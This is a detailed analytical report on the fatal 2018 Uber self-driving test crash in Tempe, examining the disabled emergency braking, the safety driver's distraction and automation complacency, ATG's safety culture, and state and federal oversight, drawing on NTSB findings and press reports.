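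David Zuby, then chief research officer at IIHS, said in the institute's own publication that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash." He was more cautious in a phone interview carried by Claims Journal (2018), saying only that it was possible Herzberg might not have died. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Based on the tests, Volvo's system would likely have made the impact much slower and could plausibly have prevented it.

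### ATG's changes after the crash

By the time ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed every part of this arrangement:

- It moved its own radars to a new frequency, at which they still worked well and no longer interfered with Volvo's.

- It worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command the brakes. The choice depends on the circumstances.

- It left Volvo's collision warning and AEB on while its own system drove.

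- It removed action suppression, first shortening the period to less than a second and testing the effect.

- It let the software brake hard even if this would only soften an impact.

- It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

ATG reported no increase in false alarms or in hard braking for nonexistent hazards. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from the company and applies to its slow tests in Pittsburgh, with software that ATG had also improved in other ways. The same changes might have produced more false alarms at 45 mph with the March 2018 software.

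ATG reran the crash with its September 2018 software, but this did not test the new emergency rules because the software started to brake long before an emergency arose.

### Technical fault or management decision

The restrictions were arguably a technical matter, since each responded to a problem that no manager could have fixed by giving an order. The software raised false alarms, the radars shared frequencies, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, and it says Volvo's AEB was deactivated because of technical complexities. Volvo, which knew its own system best, agreed with ATG that the AEB and ATG's system could not run together.

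The held-back braking is harder to call a malfunction, because here too the software did what ATG had designed it to do. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described the technology as showing "a cascade of poor design decisions." That phrase does not specify who made the decisions or why.

The case for a management decision starts with the alternatives. ATG and Volvo solved the radar and brake problems within nine months of the crash, so the companies could overcome these obstacles once they made it a priority. ATG could have delayed testing on public roads until then. It could also have tested at lower speeds, which required no engineering. By the same arithmetic as before, a stop within the old limits takes about 16 meters from 25 mph, compared with 42 meters from the speed in Tempe. ATG could also have sounded the alert when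 suppression began. Frequent false alerts might have taught safety drivers to ignore the sound, but an alert does not cause an extreme maneuver, so ATG's stated reason for withholding the brakes does not explain why it gave no alert.

In a 2018 Business Insider investigation, company insiders blamed the decision to turn off the car's ability to stop itself on chaos inside the organization. According to employees and documents cited in the article, part of the motive was to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018. If this is right, comfort had some influence on a safety decision. The phrase "erratic vehicle behavior" in the preliminary report is consistent with concern about either comfort or safety, since a car that often brakes for nothing is both unpleasant and dangerous. But the sources were anonymous, and ATG mentioned only false alarms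 in its explanation to the NTSB.

The NTSB's central finding on the braking systems was that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) deactivated Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities," which removed a layer of protection. ATG's own software braked less hard than Volvo's automatic emergency braking and would not brake at its maximum to lessen the impact of a crash. In some respects, the car therefore had weaker protection under computer control than when it left the factory. The NTSB discusses these issues under ATG's management of safety risk.

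The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that the primary fault lies in how the company arranged for a human to catch the car's mistakes, and that the technical causes come second because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. This is a fair point about prototypes in general, but it understates how hard the braking rules made the human's job. Under those rules, Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard in the situations with the least time to react, and the system gave her no warning when one began.

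On these facts, the technical problems were real, and management chose to drive at 45 mph on public roads before solving them. An engineer could defend each restriction separately, but ATG also needed a way to stop the car if all of them applied at once, and it relied on the safety driver for that.

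## The safety driver's inattention

ATG's emergency rules left the final decision to Rafaela Vasquez, but she was looking down for five of the six seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB attributed her inattention to her personal phone and to automation complacency, a known weakness of people who supervise automated systems. The evidence that she was using her phone is strong but indirect, and the link to complacency is harder to establish.

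### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera facing into the car filmed Vasquez throughout the drive. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. NTSB investigators analyzed her glances and found that she spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking toward the bottom of the center console.

The safety driver's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, during her first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue. At the speed limit there, a car travels more than 500 meters in that time.

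In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began six seconds before impact, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg. When she looked up, she had almost no time to brake. Police put that moment at 0.5 seconds before impact, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). The NTSB put it at one second.

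The camera did not film what the safety driver was looking at. About 15 minutes before the drive, it recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Investigators noticed a slot there that could have held a phone at a good angle for the driver, but the video does not show a phone in it.

Tempe police requested records from the companies behind three video apps on one of Vasquez's phones. Quartz reported that she had not used Netflix or YouTube before the crash, and that police found no sign of texting or talking. Hulu first sent police another customer's data by mistake, but the records for Vasquez's account showed that it had been streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show. The NTSB examined the records police had obtained and found that her account streamed continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.,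 a period that includes the whole drive on public roads.

The NTSB also considered whether she was tired or under the influence of drugs or alcohol. She had arrived home from her previous shift at 3:15 a.m. and had visited family in Tucson, 109 miles away, before starting work again that evening. But she had time for seven hours of sleep, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Nobody tested her for alcohol or drugs. A police officer trained to recognize drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

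### What Vasquez and her lawyers said

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her own phone had been in her purse since before the drive and that her company phone was on the passenger seat. She said she had been attending to the tablet moments before the crash. According to Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018), the police report contradicted her statement that she had not been using her mobile devices.

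Her lawyers in the later criminal case said she was only listening to the show, through the car's Bluetooth connection, and that Uber allowed this. They also said she had been looking at work messages.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| She was using the tablet | Reporting events on it was part of her job | She had not touched it for 19 minutes, it displayed nothing that needed a response, and she was looking below it |
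| She was reading work messages | A message can be read without leaving a trace of texting | By her own account, her company phone was on the passenger seat |
| She was only listening to the show | Streaming records cannot establish whether anyone is watching | Listening gives no reason to look down 23 times in three minutes |
| She was watching the show | She had placed a phone where she kept looking, and the stream ran throughout the drive | No footage shows the screen |

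The tablet explanation is the weakest, because the tablet's data are evidence against it. The lawyers' two claims are stronger together than separately, since Vasquez could have listened to a show on one phone while reading messages on the other. That would explain her glances about as well as watching the show would, but it conflicts with what she first told investigators about where her phones were.

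Watching the show is the most likely explanation, but it is an inference. The NTSB's statement of probable cause is more definite, as is a separate statement by its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg. He wrote that she spent 34 percent of the time looking at her cell phone, but that figure measures how long she looked toward the bottom of the console. Whether she was watching a show or reading messages hardly matters for the crash itself, because either would have taken her eyes off the road, but it matters more for whether she was breaking a rule.

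### How long an attentive driver would have had

Five of the six streetlights near the site were working, and NTSB investigators who went there at the same time of night found that they could see much better than the car's very dark footage suggests. However, Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors.

Four days after the crash, police had an officer of Herzberg's height stand with a bicycle, in similar dark clothes, at several points along her likely path. A second officer drove the crash car toward the site and could see the first from 637 feet away. The driver was going 5 mph and presumably expected to see someone, so 637 feet is closer to an upper limit than to the distance at which a driver going 45 mph would see a pedestrian. The NTSB also confirmed that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from Vasquez's seat in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

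The agency then estimated how long an attentive driver would have had to notice Herzberg and start braking. It used two starting points:

- *5.6 seconds before impact, 350 feet away.* The sensors first detected Herzberg at this point. The car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually scan the area outside the travel lanes, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her yet.

- *3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away.* The car had come out of the curve, and Herzberg had just entered the lane next to it. A driver looking ahead in the usual way would have had her in view.

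The NTSB calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with full braking at 0.92 g. It concluded that a driver had to start braking within 3.5 seconds of the earlier point or 1.9 seconds of the later one, and summarized this as "2 to 4 seconds." It appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact at each point (5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5 and 3.9 − 2.1 = 1.8). Rounding probably explains the difference between 1.8 and the published 1.9.

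This method slightly understates the time available. The time to impact comes from a car that hardly slowed down, whereas a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground. Comparing distances avoids the problem. This is simple arithmetic with the NTSB's own inputs:

1. A speed of 44 mph is 19.7 meters, or 64.5 feet, per second.

2. The stopping distance at 0.92 g is 19.7² / (2 × 9.0) = 21.6 meters, or about 70 feet.

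3. From 350 feet away, the car can travel 280 feet before braking has to start, which takes 280 / 64.5 = 4.3 seconds.

4. From 243 feet away, it can travel 173 feet, which takes 2.7 seconds.

| Starting point | Subtracting times, as the NTSB appears to have done | Comparing distances |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect Herzberg (350 feet) | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Car leaves the curve (243 feet) | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

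The difference strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. HuffPost reported that police considered the crash "entirely avoidable" had Vasquez not been distracted, and that in one analysis the car would have stopped 42.61 feet short of Herzberg. Based on the NTSB's braking figures, a driver who started braking two seconds after leaving the curve would have stopped at that point.

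Even a late response would have helped a great deal. If Vasquez had looked up two seconds before impact instead of one, and had braked fully one second later, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 12 mph. (This ignores the short delay before brakes take hold.)

But these figures describe someone who is driving, and Vasquez was supervising a car that drove itself. ATG expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software made an error. An attentive safety driver would therefore have had to notice Herzberg and also decide that the car was not going to brake for her. That takes time, because a car that will brake late at first behaves the same as one that will not brake.

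An attentive safety driver's time to react would have depended on how long she trusted the car to brake for itself. ATG's software could still have stopped the car within its normal limits until it was about 42 meters from the point of impact. A safety driver who waited until then would have had about 20 meters left before she had to brake fully herself. The car covered that distance in one second, which is roughly a driver's best-case reaction time. A cautious safety driver would have intervened well before that point, because the car was keeping its speed with a pedestrian in the next lane. Still, the NTSB was right to say only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time to react.

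### Automation complacency

Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less well, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the 1995 grounding of a passenger ship near Nantucket. It concludes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation improves because they have less reason to expect a failure.

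The NTSB's sources include an early laboratory study of the problem, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

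The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

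The experiment compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied, which is slightly different from the comparison the NTSB draws. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. The experiment therefore suggests that people stop checking a system once its behavior becomes steady. The NTSB relies on other research for its claim that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails.

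ATG's test drives resembled the constant condition in some ways. The car repeatedly drove the same loop, and by the time of the crash it had driven for 19 minutes without needing Vasquez. But the same study also found that participants who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability, which fits the Tempe crash less well.

Vasquez's official job was close to that single-task condition. She also had to report events on the tablet, a colleague's task until ATG went from two people per car to one, but she had none to report in the last 19 minutes. If the laboratory result applied directly, she should have been able to monitor the road well. She had apparently added the competing task herself.

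This is limited evidence about Vasquez, because the participants spent two hours in total on a computer simulation, while Vasquez had worked for ATG for nine months and had mostly watched a car work as intended. Watching for rare events is tiring, and people tend to get worse at it over time. Someone who monitors well for half an hour in a laboratory may well look for something else to do after months of evening shifts.

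Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Vasquez's 73 earlier runs of the loop, about 820 miles in all, may have given her more reason to trust the car without making her any better at watching it.

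### Error or violation

The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors from violations. An error is unintentional, such as forgetting a step or misjudging a situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually without intent to harm. A safety driver whose mind wanders after half an hour of empty road makes an error, but one who watches a television show on the job commits a violation.

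The NTSB's account of Vasquez's inattention does not separate an ordinary lapse from a deliberate choice. One finding describes her prolonged visual distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency," which suggests an ordinary lapse. However, the agency's analysis calls her 26.5-second glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction." ATG prohibited phone use behind the wheel and covered the rule in the first week of training. Arizona law also bars people from watching broadcast television while driving.

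The timing suggests that Vasquez's streaming was a violation. She had placed a phone in the console before she left the garage, and the stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached public roads. The computer had not yet driven her on a public road that evening, so a decline in vigilance during this drive cannot explain why she started the show.

If the lawyers are right that Uber allowed safety drivers to listen to shows, starting the stream was not in itself a violation. She would still have looked away from the road for a third of the time, and reading work messages on a phone would probably have broken the same rule, unless ATG made an exception for them. The NTSB mentions no exception for listening to shows or for reading work messages.

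Complacency could still explain why she broke the rule. After 73 uneventful runs, a person may conclude that the car can drive safely without supervision and that watching a show will do no harm. In his statement, Landsberg asks why someone would behave like this, points to the 73 successful trips and answers, "Automation complacency!" On this view, complacency had built up over earlier shifts and affected her judgment of the risk before she looked away.

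Her experience with alerts may have added to that confidence. Earlier in the drive, she had responded to a disengagement alert within three seconds, even though the show was already streaming. A safety driver could come to expect from this that the car will alert her whenever she needs to take over. When the car approached Herzberg, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

This is plausible, but the 73 runs cannot prove it, because boredom would also grow with each lap of the same loop. Many people also use their phones in cars without automation, and Landsberg himself says that distracted driving has reached epidemic proportions. Automation probably made the longest glances possible, since a person steering an ordinary car could hardly look down for 26.5 seconds at 45 mph without leaving the lane.

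Comparing her earlier drives could have helped distinguish between these explanations. Complacency or boredom would be a good explanation if she had watched the road closely on her first runs and looked down more on later ones, but habit would be a better one if she had used her phone from the beginning. The NTSB published gaze data only for the crash trip, so nobody outside the investigation can make this comparison.

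Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. ATG probably missed other violations, because it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Vasquez was not among the 18, and no colleague had ever reported her.

These cases make it harder to treat her conduct as the failing of one unusual person. They do not establish that complacency was the cause, because the NTSB does not say what the 18 were doing with their phones or how long they had been in the job. James Reason called rule-breaking that becomes habitual, often where nobody enforces the rule, a "routine violation". That fits a workforce where people kept using their phones and managers rarely checked, and it could apply even if nobody trusted the car too much.

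Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader version of this argument, drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. He argues that an operator's error is a product of the operator's working environment, so preventing errors means changing that environment. Dobbe also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency after an accident to focus on what the operator did wrong and overlook what made sense to her at the time.

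The warning partly applies to Tempe. An observer who knows how the drive ended will see every downward glance as reckless, but Vasquez had looked down in the same way for more than half an hour without incident. ATG had given her a monotonous job, alone at night, in a car that did not alert her when she looked away. Her inattention could be a product of these conditions and still be a choice. Other safety drivers did the same job, and there is no evidence that most of them watched television while doing it.

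The most reasonable reading is that Vasquez deliberately broke a rule, that automation made this easy, and that complacency probably made it seem safe. The NTSB's phrase is too strong if it means that complacency typically leads people to start watching a television show. The research the NTSB cites is about people who monitor poorly while doing their assigned tasks. Neither the 1993 experiment nor the review by Parasuraman and Manzey establishes that complacency makes people break rules.

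Errors and violations call for different remedies. Shorter shifts, varied routes and a second person in the car can help a driver whose attention drifts. A rule against phones doesn't help that driver, and it stops a deliberate violation only if the driver expects someone to notice. ATG's camera only recorded the driver. A camera that also sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds would have addressed both problems, and it would have gone off many times before the car reached Herzberg.

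## Safety culture at Uber and oversight by regulators

The NTSB traced ATG's weak oversight of its safety drivers to an inadequate safety culture at the company. It also criticized Arizona and NHTSA, neither of which had reviewed ATG's safety arrangements before the cars went on the road.

### The four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB assessed ATG against the four parts of a safety management system (SMS), a formal method, best known from aviation, for managing risk across an organization. ATG had no such system in March 2018.

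| Part of an SMS | Purpose | What the NTSB found at ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, responsibilities and structure | No safety plan, no safety division, no dedicated safety manager |
| Safety risk management | Decides which risks need new or better controls | Too few safeguards to cover the known limits of the software |
| Safety assurance | Checks that controls work and looks for new risks | Little review of how safety drivers behaved |
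| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates with them | Rules that staff did not sign for individually and supervisors applied unevenly |

ATG had given the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the test program running and for judging whether it was safe.

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that ATG did have a technical team for system safety, and that Uber had a separate safety team for its ride-hailing business. But ATG had no group responsible for the safety of its road tests, and no written procedure for who should assess risks or how. Staff instead had Uber's list of company "norms", which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

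The gap in risk management helps explain why ATG tolerated software that could not anticipate jaywalkers. The company relied on the safety driver to compensate, as it did when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own. Each decision is easier to defend if the driver is a dependable backup, but the NTSB found that ATG had no adequate procedure for assessing these risks. Apparently nobody was responsible for considering what would happen if the software and the driver failed at the same time.

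### How ATG checked on its safety drivers

ATG told investigators that managers spot-checked the in-car videos at random. It kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so it could not document how many checks managers had done. Vasquez had spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had looked at video of her before the crash.

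Each supervisor in Tempe had about 16 safety drivers, so watching ten minutes of video of each driver every week would have taken less than three hours a week. If Vasquez had looked away on earlier shifts nearly as often as on the night of the crash, even a short sample would probably have shown it.

ATG was also lenient when it did find a violation. Its written policy placed physical use of a phone while operating a test car in the most serious of three levels of infraction, for which the penalty was dismissal. Yet ATG retrained half of the 18 drivers it caught breaking the phone rule. It may have had good reasons in individual cases, and a separate passage in the phone policy allowed lesser penalties. But a driver who knew of these cases could reasonably have concluded that a first offense might not lead to dismissal.

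The phone policy also made an exception for drivers using a mounted, hands-free device for official duties such as navigation. Vasquez's lawyers claimed that she was looking at work messages, which this exception might have allowed. The policy banned texting and dialing in a moving car but did not mention reading.

Posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the phone rule that Vasquez had learned in training. She signed a general form promising to follow the company's driver policies, and separate forms for a non-disclosure agreement and for permission to film and photograph her, but nothing specific to phones or the penalties for using them. The NTSB considers individually signed safety policies normal practice in the industry. Signing a phone policy would probably have made little difference to what she did, since she had already been taught the rule and her signature would not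 have made anyone more likely to check whether she followed it.

### From two people in the car to one

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, every test car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The other, whom ATG called a co-pilot or event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path, and noted anything unusual that the car or other road users did. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations center.

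In September and October 2017, ATG combined the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made events easier to record, and it later told the NTSB that this let one person do both. It also called the change an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez began driving alone on October 25.

Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that removing the second driver doubled the number of miles Uber could log with a pair of drivers, and that it prompted a safety driver to email concerns to Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG.

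Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that ATG dropped the second person because everything was going so well, and he called this automation complacency too, on the company's part. He may be right, but ATG's stated reasons, a better tablet and more cars, are enough to explain the decision.

The NTSB concluded that the change from two operators to one made the remaining driver's job harder and removed a safeguard. The extra work probably did not matter in Tempe, because Vasquez had no events to record in the 19 minutes before the crash. The lost safeguard mattered more, because a second person might have seen Elaine Herzberg, although someone taking notes on a laptop also looks away from the road.

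It seems more likely that a colleague would have changed Vasquez's behavior. The NTSB describes the second person as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, and few people whose job is to watch the road would stream a television show for 40 minutes with a co-worker beside them. Passengers may have had a similar effect. ATG's test cars gave rides to the public until November 2017, and Vasquez last picked up a passenger in October. So within a few weeks she went from always having a colleague in the car, and sometimes passengers, to working alone.

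The change also weakened ATG's oversight in a way the NTSB does not explicitly describe. ATG encouraged drivers to report their peers' infractions, and it usually checked video only after someone reported a possible one. Once drivers worked alone, no peer was in the car to report anything. ATG therefore needed to watch more video than before, but there is no sign that it did.

Nobody has published the figures needed to measure this effect. A monthly breakdown of the 18 known phone violations might show whether violations increased when drivers were alone, but the recorded number could also have fallen because no colleague was there to notice them.

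### Press accounts of pressure and warnings inside ATG

On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing-operations group, emailed a warning about the test program to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and the vice president of software. The email became public in December 2018, when The Information printed it in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

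Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the driver's behavior or the technology. According to The Information, he warned that the software was dangerous, that some backup drivers had not been properly trained, and that others kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle. He also advised the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety," according to Fortune (2018), which added that The Information had verified the claims with current and former employees.

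According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote in the email that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February." That would be up to 14 cases in one month, while the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents works out to about two a month. However, the NTSB's count covers only those under computer control. Miller may have included damage that occurred while people were driving, and minor scrapes such as hitting a curb, in which case both figures could be right.

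Business Insider's 2018 investigation, summarized in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, found that managers pushed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration. A former engineer told Business Insider that safety drivers felt their feedback "was not changing anything." Three former backup drivers described an arduous work environment, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports on AI failures.

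When employees at a staff meeting asked Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about infighting and dysfunction in the self-driving unit, he said several times that "we have screwed up," according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*.

These claims have different origins, and some deserve more confidence than others:

| Claim | Origin | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One person per car let ATG run more cars | Company record, given to the NTSB | Strong; Business Insider's account agrees |
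| ATG rarely reviewed driver video | Company record, given to the NTSB | Strong; ATG had no reason to exaggerate it |
| A manager warned of poor driver conduct and asked for a second person | Internal email, published by The Information | Good for the warning itself; one manager's judgment on its content |
| A car was damaged nearly every other day in February 2018 | The same email | Uncertain; the NTSB's count covers only some incidents |
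| Managers pressed engineers for a smoother ride | Press account from company insiders | Moderate; ATG gave the NTSB a different reason for limiting the brakes |

Miller's email is especially useful because he wrote it before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced him. Former employees interviewed months later could have remembered every dispute as a warning sign. The problems Miller described had existed for some time, but executives had only five days to act on his email, so their failure to prevent the crash is weak evidence of how seriously they took it.

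### Safety culture as an explanation

The NTSB found that ATG's inadequate safety culture created the conditions for the crash, including Vasquez's long distraction. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, according to the trade magazine ISHN. However, the concept of "culture" may not explain anything beyond ATG's individual failures.

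Safety culture has no single definition. The NTSB defines it as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organization approaches safety. It also cites a common definition, published in 1993 by a British advisory committee on nuclear safety, that adds "patterns of behaviour." Under the second definition, ATG's failure to watch driver video is part of its culture, so the culture can't be used to explain that failure.

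Under the NTSB's definition, culture could be a cause, because attitudes can influence behavior. But showing this requires evidence of the attitudes apart from the behavior they are supposed to explain, and the NTSB provides little. Its summary of the safety issues treats the lack of oversight of safety drivers as evidence of ATG's inadequate culture, but its statement of probable cause then explains the ineffective oversight as "a consequence of" that culture.

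One reply is that it is reasonable to infer a cause from its effects if the cause also lets us predict something new. A mechanic who infers a weak battery from dim headlights can predict that the engine will be slow to start. If it is, a weak battery explains both problems better than two separate faults would. Similarly, a poor safety culture could be the common cause of several lapses at ATG, in which case we would expect further lapses in areas unrelated to the crash.

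ATG's drug-testing policy required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. But ATG applied the policy differently from one location to another, and only employees who started by May 2017 had been tested before employment. Vasquez, hired in late June, was never tested. Her supervisor came to the scene right after the crash and could have asked her to take a test, but neither the supervisor nor anyone else in ATG's management did.

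The NTSB found no sign that the operator was impaired, so the lapses in ATG's drug testing did not cause the crash. Investigators who looked only at failures that led to Herzberg's death would have found a chain of them at any company. The drug-testing lapses are useful evidence because they were not part of that chain, yet they show the same pattern as the phone rule. In both cases, ATG wrote a strict policy and then did not make sure that anyone followed it.

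The failure to test after the crash is the most telling lapse, because a fatal collision is exactly what a post-accident testing rule is for. The missing pre-employment tests could have been an administrative oversight. Shock might excuse the supervisor, but it is a weaker excuse for the managers above.

Still, this is a weak test of the theory. The NTSB found the drug-testing lapses during a broad review of a company that had just had a fatal crash, rather than predicting them and then looking for them. Most large organizations probably have some policy that they apply unevenly. A better test would compare ATG with other developers, but the NTSB published no such comparison. Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests. If their cultures were just as poor, culture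 alone would not explain why the crash happened to Uber.

Fast growth, rather than poor attitudes to safety, may explain the lapses. ATG grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years, which can overwhelm a company's administration even if its managers care about safety. The abrupt end of pre-employment testing after May 2017 looks more like a process that broke down, or that someone stopped, than a gradual effect of poor attitudes. But ATG chose how fast to grow its test program, and a company that gave priority to safety would have slowed down until its checks caught up.

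Investigators did not find some failures that would be expected from a generally poor safety culture. ATG gave its drivers three weeks of training, calibrated its sensors on schedule and limited driving to ten hours. The NTSB criticized it for having no formal fatigue policy, but a February 2018 memo reminded supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined.

ATG's record suggests two more specific problems. The company was good at setting up rules, training and equipment but poor at checking whether they worked, as with the phone rule, the unwatched video and the missing drug tests. It was also willing to give up safeguards to test more or sooner, as with the second person in the car and, arguably, the brakes. "Inadequate safety culture" is a reasonable name for the two together, but the specific descriptions are easier to test and make it clearer what to fix. Miller's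 email supports both, since he complained that drivers kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes and asked for the second person back.

### What Arizona required

Arizona's 2015 executive order did more to encourage automated driving than to regulate it. It directed state agencies to take any steps necessary to support testing on public roads and set up a committee to advise on how best to advance that testing. It also set a few conditions for pilot programs with universities. The operator had to be licensed, authorized by the developer and able to direct the vehicle, and the owner had to show proof of financial responsibility.

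The order also allowed the director of the Arizona Department of Transportation to add rules, although nobody had instructed the department to do so. This authority is relevant to the NTSB's finding that the department's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash.

Governor Doug Ducey issued a second order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state if the system failed, and were registered and insured. The department had no process for verifying these statements. Companies testing with a person aboard had to obey existing law but did not have to submit anything, so ATG submitted nothing.

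Under the second order, the state asked companies for less information if there was a person in the car. This makes sense if the person is a reliable safeguard, but the state did not ask how companies trained their drivers, kept them attentive or checked on them. In November 2019 the NTSB reported that Arizona had still not changed these requirements. Any developer except Uber could test there as ATG had.

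### Voluntary federal guidance

NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, had no safety standards for automated driving systems. It also did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking, so Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's system.

NHTSA instead had guidance. The version in force at the time of the crash, from September 2017, listed 12 safety areas and encouraged developers to publish a self-assessment covering them. Submission was voluntary, and NHTSA neither approved nor publicly evaluated the reports. The guidance encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention, the issue that turned out to matter most in Tempe, was "reasonable and appropriate."

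By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. ATG submitted its own in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

Despite the lack of rules, companies could have used the guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads that SAE International published in 2015. These covered the training and oversight of safety drivers.

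### Whether stricter rules would have helped

Arizona could have set requirements like those in California and Pennsylvania. California has had permit rules since 2014. Applicants must give their drivers special training, test under controlled conditions first, and then report crashes and the number of times the system disengages. Pennsylvania had no guidance when ATG tested in Pittsburgh before the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced it significantly. Under this guidance, developers testing above 25 mph need either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single driver.

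Pennsylvania's guidance would have applied to ATG's tests in Tempe, which ran at up to 45 mph with one person in the car. ATG would have had to put the second person back or explain to the state why its training made up for having only one. The state's reviewers seem to have read applications carefully, since they asked all six applicants for more information before granting a permit. However, participation was voluntary, and a company in ATG's position could have chosen the training option.

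California's approach might have done less. ATG had a three-week training program, a test track and a rule that drivers must watch the road, so it could probably have described an acceptable program in an application. Its main weakness was that it did not check whether drivers followed the rules, and a regulator could not easily have learned that from the application. The regulator would have had to ask for records of the checks or inspect the operation.

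Reporting requirements can also have unwanted effects. According to research by Koopman and Osyk, which the NTSB cites, a developer could reduce the number of disengagements it reports in California by making its system slower to hand over control, which could increase the risk. The NTSB acknowledged that there were no comprehensive studies of whether state rules made testing safer, and that California and Pennsylvania might not have the best approach.

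### ATG's reorganization

After the crash, ATG reviewed its operations and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture. The consultants recommended a safety management system and a senior manager for operational safety. They also advised ATG's leaders to tell all employees that a robust safety culture was a core value, which suggests that the leaders had not made this clear enough.

By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, ATG had changed how it was organized and how it supervised its drivers, alongside its technical changes to the software and brakes:

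- It created a separate safety department under a newly hired head with long experience in safety management. Training and operational safety moved there from the operations department and became independent of the development and testing teams.

- It put two people in every car again, now called "mission specialists," and limited each to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

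- It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

- It had employees sign the phone and disciplinary policies separately, and it gave the NTSB records showing regular drug tests before employment and at random.

- It allowed any employee to report a safety concern and request that testing stop.

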